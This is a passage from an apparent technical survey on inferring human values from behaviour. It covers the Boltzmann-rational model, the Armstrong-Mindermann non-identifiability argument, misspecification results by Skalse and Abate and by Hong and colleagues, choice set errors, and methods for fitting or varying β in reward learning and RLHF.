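The true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects the person. In the 2018 conference version, Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers change what they will pay for goods. The effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people sometimes change their own judgement after hearing an argument. From this they argue, without proof, that the true pair contains information that is not in the behaviour. The formal results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language,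 since one could design a language in which the true pair takes a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

With added assumptions about people, an observer can pick out the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a sensible choice and observation alone cannot establish them. Suppose the short-sighted chooser takes the far option whenever both options are months away. An observer who assumes that people choose more wisely in advance will infer that she values the far option more, while one who trusts only immediate choices will infer from the same record that she values the near option more. People judge what others want and where they go wrong all the time, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

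Knowing how a person reaches a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds four tens. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and thinks four tens are unlikely given the cards, or perhaps because she is fond of Bob, wants him to win, and judges from his confidence that he has them. If Alice were a program, one could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables to read.

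Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a related result about people who learn by trial and error but misperceive the outcomes. Suppose a person mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time then seems to her to succeed 70% of the time, and she behaves exactly like an unbiased person in a world where it does. An observer who sees only actions can only guess which of the two she is. The observer can sometimes tell by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives it up, but a person with strong confirmation bias, who dismisses failures of options she already believes in, keeps choosing it. This test cannot detect the bias of someone who misses some successes but notices every failure, because she reacts to the forced failures just as an unbiased person would.

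These results count against learning from behaviour without a model of the human, but the Boltzmann-rational model is such a model. It takes β to be positive, which rules out the anti-rational account. Mindermann and Armstrong object that the model assumes too much, because it does not allow for bias. They hope researchers can find weaker assumptions that still suffice.

### Which errors the model tolerates

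Every human model is wrong to some extent. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors spoil the inference for three standard models: perfect rationality, the action-level Boltzmann model and the causal-entropy model. A learner that uses the action-level model still finds the right optimal policies if the person's most likely action is always the best one, regardless of how often she chooses each of the other actions.

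Suppose the commuter takes her 10-minute route 90% of the time and the 11- and 12-minute routes 5% each. The Boltzmann model instead predicts that she would take the 11-minute route more often than the 12-minute one. A learner that assumes β = 1 and gives each route its own reward will put both slower routes 2.9 points below the fastest. It correctly recommends the fastest route, but if roadworks close that route, the equal rewards give it no basis for choosing the 11-minute route over the 12-minute one.

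Let g be the true rule that turns a person's reward function into her policy, and let f be the rule that the learner assumes. If her reward function is R, the learner observes g(R) and infers some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model is robust to the error if R′ is always equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

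| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Action-level Boltzmann | Any, if she takes every action sometimes and her likeliest actions are exactly the best ones | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. The causal-entropy model is less robust than the action-level model because it adds a bonus for keeping several good options open. On the road map from A to B, suppose the two routes that share the forking road are equally good, both are better than the direct route, and a driver takes the forking road 55% of the time. Her most likely action is the best one, so the action-level model gets the right answer. The causal-entropy model predicts that she would take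 the forking road 67% of the time if all three routes were equally good, so from 55% it wrongly infers that the direct route is best.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why with the example of a person who can go from one place to another directly or through a third place. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 90 points to the first step of the detour and taking 100 from the second doesn't change her behaviour, because the second change is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 at the start. A learner that assumes 0.9 therefore cannot determine from her behaviour whether her rewards include these changes. With a factor of 0.95, however, they make the detour 5 points worse, and large enough changes of the same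 kind would outweigh everything else she cares about.

The models are equally sensitive to wrong beliefs about how the world works. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an attempted step to the right is equally likely to end on the square to the right, the square above that one or the square below it. One reward function might give 1 point for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 point per attempted step, so behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. On a grid that is not slippery, the first function rewards a step to the right and the second penalises it.

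The 2023 theorems assume infinite data, so the learner knows the person's policy exactly. They also require exact equivalence, so even a trivial error in the reward function counts as a failure. They therefore do not show how much harm a slightly wrong discount rate would do.

The results partly favour the Boltzmann model, which Skalse and Abate call substantially more robust than perfect rationality. A later plain-language summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the model's inferences as reasonable in a fairly broad range of situations. That range includes people whose errors follow a different pattern from the one the model assumes, as long as they usually choose what is best, but it excludes the short-sighted chooser, who is more likely to choose the worse option.

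### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapper keeps her from noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. It makes this mistake because reward-rational choice treats every other option in the assumed set as one she could have chosen but didn't.

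Some of these errors are harmless on average. If the shopper had noticed both packs and bought the better one, the robot's knowing about a third pack that she would never buy would make little difference. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from her real options as from the assumed ones, and if each of the two sets is equally likely to be the real one, because swapping the real and assumed sets turns any loss into an equal gain. In their simulations, a robot that assumed too few options scored 0.04 points lower on average than a robot that knew the real ones, and a robot that assumed too many scored 0.04 points higher.

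The harmful cases arise when the best option in the robot's set of options was never open to the person. In the simulations, a person demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava, which she wanted to avoid. In one case she had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other poor route and included several shorter routes with less lava that she could not have taken. Her choice was therefore the worst in the set, and the robot inferred that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible. When the robot's set left out some of her real options and included a better one that she lacked, the average loss was 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7. When it included all her real options as well as the better one, the average loss was 0.23.

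Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. If the robot's set includes everything the person could have done, it normally contains something worse than her choice, so the robot cannot mistake her choice for the worst one available. Assuming too many options does not prevent the mistake about the peanuts, where the robot's set was too large.

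## How much the errors matter and whether they can be corrected

How often the Boltzmann-rational model leads a learner to the wrong values depends on how people err and on how much a small mistake in the human model changes the inferred rewards. Researchers have tried to repair the model by adjusting β or by modelling the errors themselves.

### How people depart from the model

The Boltzmann-rational model treats each error as independent of earlier ones. If the commuter has taken her 11-minute route four days in a row and her rewards are known, the model still gives that route a probability of 24% on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that people are more consistent than this. They assign probabilities to whole policies instead of paths, with each policy's probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected total reward.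 In the simplest version, every commuter has one fixed route, 24% of commuters always take the 11-minute route, and a single trip shows an observer which route a commuter always takes. The full model also includes partly random policies, so its predictions change more gradually as trips are observed.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recorded games lasted about three minutes each and covered three kitchen layouts. Both models used the game's rewards and the play so far to predict a player's next action. The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The policy model, which used no human data from before the game, did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other players.

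These results make the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. In most of the recorded actions the player did nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, the Boltzmann model predicted better, although the policy model and the imitation model still beat it. They also set β to the lowest value at which simulated players still earned a reasonable reward, rather than fitting it to the real players. There is stronger evidence that players are consistent, since a version of the policy model that assumed more consistent players predicted better in all three kitchens.

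Consistency alone does little harm to reward inference. Someone who always walks around an obstacle on the right, when both ways are equally short, departs from the model. A learner may wrongly conclude that she prefers the right-hand side, but she loses nothing if the learner acts on that conclusion. Milli and Dragan showed that a model that predicts behaviour less accurately than another can still be better at inferring goals. Laidlaw and Dragan later argued that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot recover the reward from behaviour, which goes too far given the earlier result.

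Researchers cannot easily test reward inference on real people, because they do not know people's true rewards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) therefore used simulated people with known rewards and biases. It created each bias by changing one part of value iteration. For example, lowering the discount factor produces a myopic person, and inflating the chances of good outcomes produces an optimist. It tested eight such changes, including Boltzmann noise, in 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions.

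If the learner knew the bias, biased people were often easier to learn from than rational ones. With 30 observed actions, seven of the eight changes, all but a distorted sense of gains and losses, had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did. Rational people often do the same thing whatever their exact rewards are. A rational person choosing between an item and nothing takes the item whether it is worth 1 or 2 to her. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often when it is worth 2, so the learner can estimate its worth from how often she takes it.

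Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation. A car merged between two others, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping her speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the learner typically gave the true weight a probability of 25%, the same as guessing. When she planned only three steps ahead, the probability rose to 50%, because a driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake.

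When the learner instead assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its inferences became much worse. Chan and colleagues found that this mistake mattered far more than which bias the person had, and that the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. A rough model of the bias was often good enough. For example, the learner still did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it treated someone who plans only a few steps ahead as someone who discounts the future steeply. Some of the error may come from the fixed β, since a high β makes the learner treat each choice as very strong evidence of what the person wants.

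### From a small error in the model to an error in the reward

A nearly correct human model does not necessarily give nearly correct rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measured the gap between person and model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probability for each action matches the person's and grows when the person takes actions that are unlikely under the model. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

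The discouraging result concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers high numbers if her reward parameter is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The learner sees her pick 1 and infers a parameter near 1. But her parameter could be near 0, and she could have picked 1 because she is also oddly attracted to a tiny range of numbers around it. If the range is narrow enough, her overall behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts, yet the inferred parameter is as wrong as it can be. Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any set of recorded actions, however closely her overall behaviour has to match the model. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because her quirk must fall on exactly the actions that the learner recorded.

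The encouraging result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

A small change in the person's behaviour can move the peak of a nearly flat hill much further than the peak of a sharply curved one, so the guarantee is weak when c is small. In the comparison formula with β = 1, the curvature is 0.25 if the two options are equally good, but only 0.0066 if their rewards differ by 5 points. If the rewards can differ that much, the factor 2/c is about 300 instead of 8.

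Log-concavity can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up from the centre is best if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the curve has two peaks. The theorem also doesn't protect against large biases. Given the short-sighted chooser's true rewards, a model with β = 5 assigns a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to her taking the near option, but she takes it 88% of the time. The bound allows a very large error when the divergence is this large.

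In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the reward error shrank as the model came closer to the person. They simulated people in three gridworlds who underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too steeply, and players of the game Lunar Lander who misjudged their engines or were still learning. They also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the position of the landing pad, and its estimate improved as the researchers moved its human model step by step from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the learner had to infer only one number and the human model moved straight towards the right answer. A researcher who doesn't know the right answer may improve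 a model in some respects and make it worse in others.

Skalse and Abate concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They criticised Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and for leaving log-concavity largely unexamined. They also rejected Hong and colleagues' measure of the distance between reward functions. Two functions can be very close by this measure but lead to opposite choices, for example if one puts an option 0.01 above the alternative and the other puts it 0.01 below. If both put the option above the alternative, one by 1 and the other by 100, they are far apart but lead to the same choice.

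Their own measure first removes differences that do not affect how a reward function ranks policies, then scales what remains to a standard size. The resulting distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. Most pairs of unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. By this measure, the Boltzmann model tolerates an error only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward function.

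Skalse and Abate then asked what happens if a person's policy differs slightly from the model's prediction. A model can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different policies. They proved that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, meets this condition. Suppose one person values two options at 10 and 10.01, and another values them at 10.01 and 10. At β = 1, each picks her preferred option 50.25% of the time, so a tiny deviation is enough to make one person look like the other, although their preferences are opposite.

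This reversal is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. Either could be right, depending on why the choices are so evenly split. If the person hardly cares which option she gets, the reversal does her almost no harm. If she cares a lot but chooses almost at random, her behaviour would look the same, but the reversal could harm her a great deal.

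The two papers also differ on wrong discount factors. Hong and colleagues proved that the divergence shrinks to zero as the assumed factor approaches the true one, though their bound is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and factors of 0.95 and 0.9, it allows a divergence of 40, compared with 8.4 for the short-sighted chooser. Skalse and Abate proved that any difference between the factors, however small, leads to an error of at least about 0.5 for some reward function. They proved the same for wrong beliefs about how the world works.

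These proofs rely on more extreme reward functions as the difference shrinks. On Skalse and Abate's two-step detour, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 cannot detect 90 points added to the first step and 100 taken from the second. If the true factor is 0.901, the change makes the detour only 0.1 points worse. Making it 100 points worse requires adding 90,000 points and taking away 100,000. Hong and colleagues' bound rules out such cases by assuming a limit on rewards. With a limit of 100 points per step in either direction, the same difference in discounting could shift the comparison by at most 0.2 points.

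Skalse and Abate's theorems show that the model offers no guarantee without further assumptions about what people might value. They do not show that a typical small error does serious harm. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, but it is difficult to do this without excluding the true reward function.

### Adjusting β

A wrong β is harmless if the learner has the person's exact policy, as Skalse and Abate assume. But when the learner has only a few observations, β determines how strongly each one affects its conclusions. Suppose a person chooses the worse of two options that differ by 1 point of reward. If the learner assumes β = 1, this choice has a probability of 27% under her true reward function. If it assumes β = 10, the probability is 0.005%, so one such mistake is enough for the learner to almost rule out her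 true reward function.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted β to each person instead of using the default value of 1. They told the person which reward function to pursue, collected some feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. In simulations with very noisy people, the fitted value led to much better decisions than the default and did almost as well as the true value. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low.

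They also simulated biased people. Fitting β helped with myopia and with a tendency to notice only the most intense moments, but it did not help with optimism. Even where it helped, a model of the actual bias often did much better. In a study with seven real users, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which were hard to give because the controls were slippery. It made little difference for comparisons, which the users found easy. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. However, fitting β this way requires people to pursue a reward function that someone else has given them, which may be hard to arrange outside an experiment.

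The short-sighted chooser shows the limits of fitting β. To match her choices, β times the near option's advantage must equal 2, so the learner infers an advantage of 0.4 if β = 5, 2 if β = 1 and 20 if β = 0.1. With plenty of data, lowering β toward 0 therefore makes the mistake larger but never changes its sign. If a researcher fitted β to her choices while knowing that the far option was worth more, the best fit would be −1. The best non-negative value is 0, at which the learner ignores her choices. That is safer than trusting them, but the learner then learns nothing about what she wants.

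A β that varies from one choice to the next can do more. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The training procedure then sets

β = logistic(k × (t − D))

where t is the threshold at which a choice starts to lose much of its weight, and k sets how sharply it does so. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that is 10% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.98, and one that is 90% likely gets 0.02.

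Using different values of β can reverse a wrong preference. Suppose four annotators compare the same two answers, and three choose the biased one. With a single β for all four, the reward model scores the biased answer higher. If the β for the fourth annotator's choice is more than three times as high as each of the others, the sound answer scores higher. If all four choose the biased answer, no positive values of β can reverse the result.

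The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke known errors, one with 205 questions on 8 biases and the other with 30,000 test cases on 30 biases. One question describes a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The resulting language models chose biased answers significantly less often than models trained without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

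The extra information comes from the language model that judges the choices and from examples whose right answers the researchers knew. They used these examples to set t and k, and to correct the judge on biases where its judgments tended to go in the wrong direction. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot separate people's errors from their values. Anyone can check the correct answer in Linda's case, but when annotators disagree about which response is kinder or more useful, the reward model depends on what the judge treats as a bias, and the judge's mistakes affect it.

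### Modelling the errors themselves

A more ambitious correction is to learn people's biases from data, which Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 to do from demonstrations on a range of similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved only slightly on the Boltzmann assumption, and that Shah's team attributed this to the unreliable neural network they used to model the person's planning. In their own simulations, which used exact planning, Chan and colleagues found that knowing the bias helped much more.

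Some errors disappear as people gain experience. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers two assumptions about such a person and gives an observer a method for each.

Under the weaker assumption that her average shortfall shrinks to zero, the observer can predict that her latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than hers. If hers is 100 over 10,000 choices, the observer's is at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice. But the observer may not be able to learn by any method how she ranks the genres she has given up.

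The stronger assumption is that she is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true rewards. The observer can then infer the differences in reward from the logarithms of her choice frequencies. If a commuter ends up using her three routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, then at β = 1 the second route's reward is about 1 point below the first's, and the third's is about 2 points below the first's. Her early mistakes distort the frequencies, but their influence fades as she makes more choices. This method can correct for inexperience, but not for a bias that persists with experience. If the short-sighted chooser never learns to value the far option properly, her estimates never approach the true rewards, and the observer still concludes that she prefers the near option.
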